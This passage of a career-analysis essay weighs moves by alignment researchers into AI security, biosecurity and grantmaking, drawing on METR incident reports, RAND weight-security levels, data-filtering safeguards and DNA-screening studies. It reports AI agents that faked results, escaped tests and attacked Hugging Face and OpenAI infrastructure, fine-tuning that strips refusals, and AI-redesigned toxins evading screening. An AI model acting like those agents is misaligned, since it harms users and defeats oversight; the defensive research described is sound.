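METR has since looked for the skills it lacked, advertising in *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* for specialists to investigate incidents inside AI companies. A similar post on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* asks for security, coding, threat modeling and language-model research together. Few people have all four, so an alignment researcher with some security knowledge would be a strong candidate. There may be plenty of work for them, depending on how many investigations AI companies allow. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause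 investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. It wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with permission to run the models and analyze their training data, though companies don't have to agree to this.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An outside investigation also needs people inside the company who will talk to the investigators. Nine OpenAI researchers spoke with METR's team in some depth, and METR praised their openness. On October 9, about six weeks after the report came out, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust".

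*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both the researchers' and OpenAI's accounts of the dismissals. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR, and gave him no further details. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

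The two accounts don't entirely contradict each other. An employee whose job is to talk to an outside evaluator can still share something that company policy forbids, and outsiders can't tell whether that happened without knowing what the three shared. Either way, the case is a warning for someone considering a career in evaluation. Academic researchers usually share what they find, while people who work between an AI company and its evaluators have to decide every day what they may pass on, and they can be fired for a mistake. The letter also expressed fear that the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If so, future investigators will learn less, however skilled they are.

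METR says in its report that the team knew a harsh account might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though METR stands by its conclusions. METR also has to protect what companies tell it. It is advertising for a *Chief Information Security Officer* to lead a new security team, so even an evaluation organization now needs security professionals.

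### What protecting a model involves

Anyone who steals a model's weights (its parameters) can run the model without its developer's restrictions. RAND (2024) described five security levels for weights, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic access control, more than one proof of identity at login |
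| 2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Records of every sensitive action, guarded data centers, outside reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, tests by an elite outside team |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, occasional integrity tests of employees |
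| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach the fifth level and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

Most of this is ordinary security work, though unusually demanding. People who manage *access control* decide which staff and programs may use the weights, for what, and with whose approval. Some experts RAND consulted thought the weights couldn't be safe unless at most a few dozen people had access, while others thought restricting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. Staff who handle *insider threats* vet and train colleagues, watch for unusual behavior and give people a way to report concerns. *Incident response* means keeping qualified people available to detect an intrusion, contain it and repair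 the damage.

*Hardware* matters more at the higher levels, where RAND no longer trusts software alone to protect the most critical points. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so a physical limit on outgoing data can make theft slow. If a model takes up 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 megabyte per second, copying it takes at least

(2 × 10¹²) ÷ 10⁶ = 2 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 23 days,

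which gives a security team time to notice. The experts argued about this measure too, because some thought it would badly disrupt legitimate use.

Little of the scheme involves machine learning. Only seven measures across all five levels are listed under the model's own resilience, and only two of those are among the roughly 40 that the third level adds. Training a model to withstand hostile inputs, or detecting such inputs and suspicious outputs, requires a machine-learning specialist, but limiting how many requests one account can make does not. RAND may have understated the role of machine learning, since 22 of its 32 interviewees specialized in information security or insider threats. But the interviewees included senior security staff from leading AI companies, who presumably know what work their teams do.

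An alignment researcher can contribute to this work without joining a security team. RAND thanks Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, among other experts, for insights it used. Researchers who study the inside of models also know what they need the weights for, which helps in designing software that allows only those uses.

Protecting ideas may require more help from alignment researchers than protecting weights does. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the security levels to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. RAND notes that these are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. Someone can reveal some of them in a short conversation, which no hardware limit will catch. A security officer can count the copies of a model, but would need a machine-learning expert to identify which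 experimental results a rival would most like to have.

The best argument for alignment researchers working in security is that AI agents can act like disgruntled employees. The agents that attacked Hugging Face began inside OpenAI's systems, with permission to install software, and OpenAI reports that they compromised parts of its own research infrastructure. That counts against Garriga-Alonso's view that datacenter security isn't really a problem. RAND's precautions against insiders, such as training and vetting, are designed for human insiders. Guarding against agents requires reading their reasoning, building monitors that can flag dangerous actions, and testing those monitors on models that misbehave. Alignment researchers already build such models. Employers have begun to advertise for people with both alignment and security skills. Effective Altruism's job board lists a research post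 at OpenAI on security risks from AI agents, and Apollo Research has advertised for an "AI Security and Control Researcher".

### Who gets the security jobs

Demand for security skills is high. Zurek (2026), in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, counted the skills attached to AI safety and security jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. Of 645 postings at six AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, 314 (48.7%) called for information security, more than called for software engineering (39.2%) or research (37.1%).

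80,000 Hours lists jobs it thinks could do a lot of good, so its board leaves out many ordinary posts in sales or product development and probably overstates security's share of all vacancies at these companies. It also misses jobs that companies fill without advertising. A posting shows that an employer wants someone, but not how many good people apply.

Zurek's figures also roughly indicate what kind of person employers want. A posting can carry several labels, so the same job may appear in both of the last two columns.

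| Employer | Security postings | Also labeled software engineering | Also labeled research |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six AI developers | 314 | 129 (41%) | 52 (17%) |
| Everyone else | 369 | 102 (28%) | 140 (38%) |

Security jobs at the AI developers are over twice as likely to call for software engineering as for research. An alignment researcher who programs well might qualify for some of these jobs, but so would a great many software engineers. Research matters more at universities, where 32 of the 45 security postings also called for it. The skill labels cover only the most important skills for each job, and "research" doesn't necessarily mean machine learning.

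There seem to be no public figures on who gets hired, but RAND's description of a good security team suggests that employers want security professionals. From the third security level on, RAND recommends people with concrete experience of skilled, persistent attackers, and at the fourth level also experience of dealing with intelligence agencies. A researcher can't get that experience from a course. 80,000 Hours thinks deep expertise is unusually valuable in information security, so someone who has only read about the subject has less to offer here than in most policy jobs.

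The shortage of people trained in AI security still gives some researchers a reason to move. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds very few programs that train them and notes that both regulators and companies need them. But this reason doesn't apply if the job would otherwise go to an experienced security engineer who needs only a month to learn how language models work.

### When AI finds the flaws

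Learning security takes time, and AI is changing the work quickly. *Talent Constraints* leaves open how models like Anthropic's Mythos will affect the need for security staff, and calls for a good forecast. The July attack shows how fast agents can now work. An agent found working credentials for Hugging Face exposed on the internet, and less than a day later it discovered a flaw that gave access to files on the company's server.

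AI could increase or reduce the demand for people. The hours a security team needs are roughly

number of flaws found × hours of human work per flaw.

If AI finds ten times as many flaws and cuts the human work on each by 80%, the team needs twice as many hours as before. With a 95% cut, it needs half as many. An increase seems more likely for now, because the time often goes to confirming that a flaw is real, writing a fix that doesn't break anything else, and getting everyone to install it. RAND gives the example of the breach at LastPass, a password manager, which began with a flaw in software on an employee's home computer. A fix had been available for more than two years.

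Attackers can use the same models, which makes slow repairs more dangerous. Employers will therefore probably want more people who can update systems across a large organization without interrupting its work. Models may eventually take over much of the repair work too, but people will still have to decide who gets access, whom to trust, and when to shut down a system even though doing so hurts the business.

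A researcher who spends two years learning to find software flaws could therefore finish just as models make that skill less valuable. Learning to contain and monitor AI agents looks like a better use of that time, because it builds on what alignment researchers already know and companies need more of it as they deploy more agents. It may also be urgent. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of METR's investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last one.

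## How alignment skills transfer to biosecurity and biodefense

Garriga-Alonso calls for investment in biodefense technology, but much of that technology, such as masks and vaccines, has nothing to do with machine learning. Alignment researchers have an advantage only in the parts that do, such as safeguards on chatbots.

| Part of biodefense | What an alignment researcher adds | Who else it needs |
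|---|---|---|
| Keeping AI models from helping people make biological weapons | A great deal | Biologists who know which knowledge is dangerous |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Some help with detection software | Computational biologists, DNA manufacturers, lawmakers |
| Detecting new pathogens by sequencing | Software and statistics | Laboratories, bioinformaticians, health agencies |
| Vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests | Little without training in biology | Biologists, clinicians, regulators, factories |
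| Masks, air filters and disinfection | Nothing specific | Engineers, manufacturers, officials |

### What the largest funder asked for

Coefficient Giving expected to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity in 2026. In a call for proposals that closed in May, it listed four priorities: equipment that stops diseases spreading, technical safeguards and governance, policy and advocacy, and bringing people into the field. It was much less likely to fund detection by sequencing, ultraviolet disinfection or medical countermeasures.

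The call lists 28 example projects in the priority areas. Seven come under technical safeguards, and a machine-learning researcher could contribute to all of them. They include improving the classifiers that detect misuse of a model, and measuring how quickly models with downloadable weights are catching up in dangerous biology. None of the six equipment projects needs machine learning. One is an air cleaner that uses household textiles instead of proper filters, and another is a cheap device for counting particles inside a mask. The ten policy projects and five field-building projects mostly need advocates, lawyers and organizers. So alignment researchers have an obvious advantage in about a quarter of the examples, though the call doesn't specify how the money would be divided.

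The case for equipment is that it works against any airborne pathogen. Suppose each infected person would infect four others. If masks and clean air cut transmission by 75%, each infects

4 × (1 − 0.75) = 1

other person, and with any larger cut the outbreak shrinks, even if nobody has identified the virus. Andrew Snyder-Beattie runs the funder's biosecurity program. According to 80,000 Hours, his team thinks its plan, much of which is low-tech, could reduce the risk of the worst biological catastrophes by at least half. The obstacles are making enough masks, fitting them to different faces and persuading governments to store them. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* argues that the field needs people of any background who get things done quickly. A researcher who has built up an organization may be such a person, but so is a good logistics manager.

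Machine learning is more useful for developing vaccines and drugs, because AI can help design proteins. But the people who do this usually know both machine learning and biology. *Focus on broad and passive defense technologies* favors physical protection, but concedes that no law of physics prevents people from developing and deploying a vaccine within a day. In practice, a well-designed vaccine still has to get through trials, approval, manufacturing and distribution, and a shortage of even an ordinary ingredient like pharmaceutical-grade salt can delay a medicine.

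### Training a model without dangerous knowledge

Alignment researchers have already done good work on model safeguards. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested whether removing text on dangerous topics from the training data would be a longer-lasting safeguard.

The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used a keyword list to flag documents with at least two suspicious terms, about 8% of the total. For one model, they removed all the flagged documents. For another, they used a small classifier in the last stage of training to restore the flagged documents it classified as harmless. This two-stage filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

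The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the knowledge they lacked, using up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of biology text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing safeguards, and the researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

That is still modest protection. The 300 million tokens are only about 0.05% of the text in the original training, and the attack took 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues hope that the harder part for an attacker would be collecting good text, since the dataset they used, together with its companions, had cost over $200,000 to build. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when somebody supplied it in the prompt. A second kind of safeguard prevented that, but none of the defenses withstood further training and supplied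 text together. The models were also small. By the usual formula, training one took

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations,

over 400 times below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

All ten members of the team worked at machine-learning or AI safety groups, namely EleutherAI (a nonprofit that trains open language models), the UK's AISI, and a group at Oxford. For the biology, they relied on specialists' earlier work, mainly a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself.

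Alignment researchers are good at noticing when test questions can be answered without the knowledge they are meant to test, and the team used that skill on those questions. Each had four possible answers, so guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The team therefore made a stricter version, leaving out every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone. It didn't try to settle whether the remaining 868 questions are a good measure of danger, which is a question for biologists.

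Geoffrey Irving and Tomek Korbak were on the team while they worked at AISI. They contributed to biodefense without leaving AI safety, so they gave up one other project rather than a career.

### Rewritten proteins and DNA orders

A scientist who wants to test a new protein usually orders the DNA that encodes it from a specialist company. The company checks the customer and uses screening software to compare the order with known dangerous sequences. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that openly available AI tools could rewrite a toxic protein so that its predicted shape stayed much the same but the software no longer recognized it.

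*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) extended the test from one toxin to 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and ten from viruses. The researchers generated more than 75,000 variants, according to Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025). The software flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants. After its developers updated it, the software missed about 3%, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*.

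The study was done entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the variants would be toxic. The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall told Michigan Public that laboratory work would be an important reality check, but that treaties against biological weapons might forbid it.

Of the four team members who described their work on a Microsoft Research podcast, only Horvitz came to it mainly from AI. Wittmann trained in chemistry and synthetic biology, and turned to machine learning because engineering an organism's metabolism was very difficult. James Diggans studied computer science and microbiology, earned a doctorate in computational biology, and has run biosecurity at the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience for ten years. Tessa Alexanian is an engineer who automated biology laboratories before joining a nonprofit that works on biosecurity standards.

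The project needed every contributor. Horvitz posed the problem, Wittmann built the tests, and Diggans and another specialist chose most of the proteins. Screening companies fixed their software, and Alexanian's nonprofit took charge of access to the sensitive data. An alignment researcher might have thought of the problem, since looking for ways around a safeguard is normal alignment work, but would have struggled to build the tests.

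Better software also leaves much of the screening to people. Suppose a manufacturer gets a million orders a year, one of them malicious, and its software wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. That makes

0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

false alarms for at most one real one, so somebody has to find out who the customers are and what they want the DNA for. Some laboratories can also make DNA on their own machines, with no supplier to check the order. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) mentions a 2023 US executive order that encouraged the makers of such machines to screen their buyers.

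Screening needs carefully drafted legislation as well as good software. *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening* criticizes a bill in Congress for saying that the government "may", rather than "shall", maintain a system for spotting dangerous orders that a customer has split up, which makes the system optional. The post also recommends that the bill fund AI tools that predict what an unfamiliar sequence would do. Building those tools is work for people like Wittmann.

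### Models against virologists

The nonprofit SecureBio helped build a test of whether AI models can give the practical advice that a virologist would normally get from an experienced colleague. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts wrote over 500 questions, most of them about experiments that had gone wrong. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it. The team dropped questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, and left out some material it considered too hazardous. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

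Virologists averaged 22.1%, answering only questions in their stated areas of expertise. OpenAI's o3, a leading model in early 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

The virologists' score looks very low, but the marking was strict. Richard Moulange, a specialist in AI and biosecurity, told 80,000 Hours that a question often had about ten possible answers, of which one to five were right, and that a person had to pick exactly the right ones. There are

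10 + 45 + 120 + 210 + 252 = 637

ways to pick one to five answers out of ten, so a random guess would succeed less than 0.2% of the time.

Scientists also work together, so a lone virologist may be too weak a comparison. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a $37,000 grant to test groups of experts. Moulange says the best groups scored about 40%, still below the best model. Models still lead on a newer SecureBio test about dangerous human pathogens, for which the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 48.3% to 61% for 13 models and 31% for human experts.

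The team behind the virology benchmark came mainly from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, with others from the MIT Media Lab and a Brazilian university, according to OECD's *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025). SecureBio and the 68 experts supplied the virology expertise, while the Center for AI Safety is mostly a machine-learning group. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, soon added safeguards to its models because of the benchmark, according to the Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark*.

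A written test can't show whether a beginner with a chatbot would succeed in a laboratory, where much depends on manual skill. SecureBio also points out that the techniques it asked about are standard and that scientists use them every day for good purposes. Some of the virologists thought a model this good would greatly speed up their research, but none of those asked was using one.

Alignment researchers may become more useful here as models improve. SecureBio found a few cases in which several models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer key, and asked how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard. Alignment researchers have worked on this problem, called scalable oversight, for years, while few virologists have had reason to study it.

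### Looking for new pathogens in sewage

Most disease surveillance depends on sick people seeing a doctor or on tests for known pathogens. Blueprint Biosecurity's *Pathogen-Agnostic Biothreat Detection* warns that this leaves societies poorly prepared for new or engineered pathogens. Metagenomic monitoring means sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater, and looking for anything that shouldn't be there or is growing suspiciously fast.

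Better software can buy time. Suppose a new virus's share of the genetic material in sewage doubles every three days. A program that needs only a tenth as much of it to raise the alarm will do so

3 × log₂ 10 ≈ 10 days

earlier. But a more sensitive program is also likely to raise more false alarms. If it checks a million sequences a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000, health officials get 100 false alarms every morning and will soon ignore them. People who build monitors for AI agents have much the same problem, because they too are looking for something rare in a mass of harmless activity.

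According to *AI x Bio Hackathon*, an event page, a network called CASPER already sequences wastewater across the US. The page lists what is missing, including large-scale anomaly detection and software that gets the results to health agencies. Anomaly detection is partly machine learning, but the reporting software is ordinary data engineering.

Software engineers have moved into this work without much trouble. One who joined a wastewater project had last taken a biology class in ninth grade and learned almost everything on the job. The group had plenty of academics but lacked experience building things quickly. SecureBio has since advertised two engineering jobs that require no background in biology, one in wastewater monitoring and one in testing AI models. It had previously turned away engineers it liked because hiring depended on funding. Coefficient Giving still puts this kind of detection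 outside its core priorities, so a lack of money may limit the field more than a lack of applicants. An alignment researcher would be competing with those engineers for jobs.

### Richard Moulange's career

Moulange is the best-known person to have moved from machine learning into biosecurity policy. He took a doctorate in biostatistical machine learning at Cambridge, then managed policy on AI and biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. He also contributed to the International AI Safety Report and has since joined the UK government on secondment, according to 80,000 Hours.

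Part of Moulange's job is telling people about evidence they have missed. He still meets biosecurity experts who insist that AI will never overcome the lack of practical laboratory knowledge, and who have never heard of the virology test. A well-briefed generalist could tell them about the test, but Moulange can also explain which kinds of practical knowledge it covers and which it doesn't. He could do that sooner than most alignment researchers because his doctorate combined the two fields.

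Well-documented cases of alignment researchers leaving for biodefense are hard to find. The *Deep Ignorance* team comes closest, but its members stayed in AI safety. Some people are moving the other way. A chemist looking for work in AI safety kept hearing from people in the field that biosecurity was the natural choice.

### What newcomers may get wrong

The most obvious objection to sending alignment researchers into biodefense is that they have never worked in a laboratory. Alexanian said on the podcast that she thought everyone taking part had worked in one, and that they all knew how difficult it is to engineer biology. She hadn't enjoyed lab work and moved on to the robots and computers, but it taught her what goes wrong. A newcomer without that experience may mistake a plausible design for a working one. Models that outscore virologists now lower this barrier by answering many of a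 newcomer's questions, but they lower it for generalists too, and a newcomer can't easily tell when the model is wrong.

Newcomers may also publish something dangerous. Machine-learning researchers are used to releasing their code and data so that others can check the results, but in biology this could help an attacker. Wittmann says the screening companies fixed the first weakness within a week or two, and that the team then spent 18 to 24 months deciding what to publish and how. Some advisers wanted everything kept secret, while others said nobody could build defenses without the details.

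The team eventually sorted the sensitive material into three tiers: the rewritten proteins, the record of which ones passed screening, and the code. Anyone who wants access must apply to Alexanian's nonprofit, which gives reasons if it refuses. Alignment researchers can learn this kind of caution, and the *Deep Ignorance* team chose not to release its filtered training data. But they would be wise to ask a biosecurity specialist before starting a project, because by the time they have a result, it may be too late to keep it secret.

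The hardest thing for a newcomer to judge is who might attack. The expected number of successful attacks is

number of serious attempts × chance that each succeeds.

If there are two attempts a decade and AI raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%, the expected number of successes per decade rises from 0.02 to 0.06. With one attempt every 50 years, it rises from 0.002 to 0.006. An evaluator can learn something about the chance of success by testing a model, but nothing about the number of attempts. Diggans told Michigan Public that Twist has referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years, and that the number of people really trying to misuse synthetic DNA "may be very close to zero".

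Moulange agrees that few people want to use biological weapons, but says some do. The Soviet Union very likely produced large quantities of viable weapons, and both al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to develop them. Both groups made mistakes that he thinks AI could now help people avoid. He also cites Senate testimony by Jeff Alstott, formerly of RAND, that classified records contain evidence of interest in using such weapons on a large scale. Most alignment researchers will never see those records, so they have to rely on people who have.

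How useful an alignment researcher can be also depends on who poses the main danger. Safeguards on public chatbots matter most if the danger comes from amateurs and small groups. A government with its own scientists can train its own models, and the best protection against its weapons may be masks and clean air, where alignment researchers have nothing special to contribute.

The usual reply to these objections is that a mixed team can supply what each member lacks. The study of DNA screening supports this, but its team was unusually well connected. Horvitz could call the chief executive of a DNA manufacturer and had contacts in the White House science office. An alignment researcher gets such connections by joining an established group, but one who starts alone may not even find out which questions are too dangerous to investigate.

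Some mixed teams could be temporary. Diggans wants someone to repeat the screening study every six months, because the AI tools it used were already two years old when the results came out. If that happens, an alignment researcher could spend a few weeks on each round looking for new ways past the screening software, then return to alignment research until the next one. Biologists would choose the proteins and judge the results.

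## How funders and recruiters have judged such moves

Nobody seems to have published a study of alignment researchers who changed fields. Funders and recruiters see more candidates than anyone else, so their judgments are the best substitute. But most of what they publish is about bringing newcomers into AI safety, and very little covers moves within it.

### What recruiters want

According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, the fullest public account of hiring in AI governance is still Sam Clarke's from 2023. Clarke interviewed a few people hiring for research organizations, think tanks and AI companies, and two others about technical work. All the organizations wanted people who could develop policies in detail. That requires judging whether a policy would do good overall and working out exactly what officials or a company would have to do, and few candidates could do both.

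Technical people who could handle ill-defined questions were especially scarce. One of Clarke's examples of such a question was how good decentralized training will get. A researcher first has to decide what "good" means, for example how cheap the training has to be and how slow the connections between sites can be. An organization can give a well-defined technical question to a contractor who knows nothing about governance, but it can't do that with a question like this one. Three years later, the US limit on rented chips depends partly on the answer.

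That supports hiring researchers for questions nobody has answered yet. But some of the same recruiters complained that junior researchers knew too little about how governments make decisions and were too comfortable reasoning in the abstract. An alignment researcher might well be good at unanswered questions but have these same weaknesses.

*Talent Constraints*, Weronika Zurek's May 2026 review, found newer signs of demand for people who combine technical understanding with policy knowledge, and for experienced political operators. An alignment researcher could meet the first need by learning policy, but would need years of political work to meet the second. Zurek doesn't estimate which shortage is worse, so both sides of the argument can cite the review.

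Neither side should rely heavily on this evidence. The newer data are unpublished, and Zurek describes public information on what governance organizations need as "close to zero". Zurek is less certain about governance than about any other part of the review. Zurek had also been in AI safety for only four months and relied heavily on a few prolific sources, especially MATS and staff at Coefficient Giving. So the public evidence on what governance employers want is mainly a handful of interviews from before the UK and US institutes existed.

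Zurek also found 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance work. Most received plenty of applications, but at least a few admitted fewer people than they had room for. A researcher who filled one of those places would not displace another applicant. But the fellowship may reject the researcher for whatever reason it rejected the others.

Some researchers could fill a gap without leaving alignment by becoming research managers, who are particularly hard to find. Zurek thinks people don't need to be great researchers to be great at managing research. Management is a sensible option for someone whose own results are ordinary but who is good at helping colleagues.

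### What Coefficient Giving pays for

Budgets are easier to check than hiring needs. Zurek thinks Coefficient Giving provides well over half of the philanthropic money in AI safety, so its budget matters most. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that its technical safety team gave $157 million in more than 200 grants in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024. Its capacity-building team, which tries to bring more people into work on global catastrophic risks, gave over $150 million. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* puts the funder's total for AI safety in 2025 at over $400 million. That leaves roughly $100 million for governance and everything else, though the figures are rounded and not all of the capacity-building money went to AI.

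The funder more than tripled its technical safety giving in the year that Garriga-Alonso left alignment. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, explains in the letter that better models had made safety experiments more tractable, and that the field now mainly lacked money and talent, not promising research approaches. This means the field could use more money, but it doesn't show whether alignment is hard, because a funder could reasonably spend more on an easier problem if each grant had become more likely to produce results.

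In its call for AI governance proposals, Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy) counted a wide range of work as technical AI governance, including model evaluations, safety standards for developers, security for model weights, and ways for companies to be transparent without revealing private data. Some alignment researchers already do this kind of work, so they could have applied without changing what they work on.

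First grants under Coefficient Giving's funding call were typically $200,000 to $2 million a year, for one or two years. The funder preferred project leaders to have a record of high-quality research, which would help an established alignment researcher, and to work with an institution such as a think tank. But the call closed in January 2026. Coefficient Giving wanted its staff to spend more time finding gaps and recruiting people to fill them, so a researcher with a good idea may now have to attract a grantmaker's attention first.

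### Grants for changing careers

Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* pays individuals for study, unpaid internships and time to explore. It is open to people at any career stage, including those who already work on catastrophic risks. Its nine examples of suitable applicants include a physicist who wants to learn interpretability, a software engineer moving into information security and a computational biologist moving into DNA screening. None is an alignment researcher who wants to move into other work. The closest is a professor of machine learning or a similar subject taking a year's sabbatical to explore technical safety or governance.

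The program describes four past recipients, including Alexandra Souly, Robi Rahman and Cecil Abungu. Souly was a software engineer at Microsoft, used a grant to study machine learning, and is now at AISI, where she worked on the study of Mythos 5's attack. Rahman trained in chemical engineering, became a data scientist at Epoch AI and then joined MIRI's governance team. Abungu moved from constitutional law to AI governance.

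Bryce Cai's path is the most relevant. Cai had studied chemistry and mathematics and co-founded a computational biology company before he got a grant to move into technical AI safety. He planned to do projects on interpretability and model organisms, but accepted an internship offer from SecureBio. He built a test of how well AI agents can use biological software to design proteins, and SecureBio hired him. Cai chose biosecurity over alignment before he had spent much time on alignment, and he already knew the biology from his earlier career. He estimates that without the grant his move into AI safety would have taken several months longer.

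These are success stories that a funder chose to publish, so they show that such moves can work but not how often. They also show that a grant's effect may be modest even when the career goes well. If Cai would have made the move a few months later anyway, the grant added only a few months of his work.

BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* fund full-time moves into AI safety or biosecurity. BlueDot has awarded $5.3 million in 84 grants, an average of about $63,000. Applicants must show that they have already started the move, for example through research or policy work, and grantees must report progress every week. BlueDot generally won't pay for a master's degree or a doctorate, which it thinks is seldom the most direct route, but Coefficient Giving will. An alignment researcher who wants to test a move into biodefense seems to be eligible for either program.

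### Grants the Long-Term Future Fund made and refused

The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder that supports many individuals, has published more of its reasoning. *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* (2024) describes its clearest case of a move from alignment toward governance, a $40,680 grant to Gabriel Mukobi for nine months of a master's degree at Stanford, where he focused on technical AI governance. The fund counted his difficult alignment internships in his favor, along with his excellent grades and leadership skills. Mukobi was a student choosing a specialty, so he had much less to give up than a researcher with ten years in the field.

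Other grants helped people move into alignment instead. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) reports that Adam Shimi received $60,000 for a year of independent research to help him move from theoretical computer science.

Refusals are much harder to study. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that the fund paid out 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023 and accepted 37.4% of applications. If those two figures cover the same applications, the fund refused about

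327 ÷ 0.374 − 327 ≈ 550.

Those 550 may well have included alignment researchers who wanted to change field, but nobody outside the fund can tell. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary* describes applications that narrowly failed or succeeded, but the fund fictionalized them to protect the applicants. The public record of successful applications is also incomplete, because 52 grantees asked not to have a public report and grantees can review a report before it appears.

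The fund has said that it lowers its standard when it has more money, so the same application could fail one year and succeed the next. A refusal therefore doesn't necessarily mean the fund judged the move to be a bad idea.

### The case for recruiting others

Asya Bergal thinks many researchers would do more good by bringing others into the field. Bergal argues that someone who persuades an equally able friend to spend a career on important work has nearly doubled their own lifetime contribution in very little time. Bergal acknowledges that this depends on how good the person's own work would have been and how easily people can be persuaded.

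The value of recruiting also depends on what the recruits would have done otherwise. Suppose a researcher spends a year running a program that brings in three people, each six months sooner than they would have come anyway. The field gains 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 years of work and loses one. If the program instead brings in one person who would never have come and who stays for ten years, the field gains ten.

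Bergal's main evidence that people can be persuaded is two surveys her team ran in 2020 and 2023. Both went to people who were doing, or seemed likely to do, work the team considered important. The 2023 survey, which got 329 responses, asked people to list the four greatest influences on their careers, without suggesting any. 60% named a program or organization the team was funding, 25% a university group, 20% 80,000 Hours, and 12% an effective altruism conference.

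The survey is decent evidence that such programs influence careers, since people often named them without prompting, but it doesn't measure whether the moves were wise. It left out people who attended the same programs and then did something else, and people who entered the field and gave up. Respondents could also be right about what caused their career change even if the change was a mistake. To judge a move, the team would have needed to estimate its counterfactual impact and opportunity cost.

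### Are grantmakers the scarcest people of all?

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, makes the strongest claim about where people are needed. He expected the organization to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 with money from its main donor alone. He thought each new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. If the team made one fewer hire, that money would usually go unspent for another year. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026), Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, says he thinks people who know AI safety well underrate the job compared with research or policy. He counts only 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers in the world.

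The sums are impressive, but a grantmaker's contribution is much smaller than the money they move. If $30 million would otherwise be spent a year later, and a year's delay makes it 20% less useful, the grantmaker has added the equivalent of

0.2 × $30 million = $6 million.

That is still a lot for one person's work, and it would be more if good projects disappeared while waiting for funding. 80,000 Hours describes two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and had other job offers. They started a new organization with a grant that, according to a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, probably wouldn't have happened if her team had been slower.

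Several readers of Muehlhauser's post were skeptical. The blogger Scott Alexander named five organizations he thought could use an extra $10 million, and noted that another fund hires temporary grantmakers who distribute millions after a month or two of work. If that works, Coefficient Giving could do the same. Muehlhauser replied that some of these groups want money from other donors, that some of the extra spending would fall below Coefficient Giving's standard, and that his staff lacked time to reexamine every grantee. He also said much of the new work was designing projects and finding founders, which takes far longer than answering applications. Only some of these replies point to a shortage of grantmakers, since a high standard would leave money unspent however many people the funder hired.

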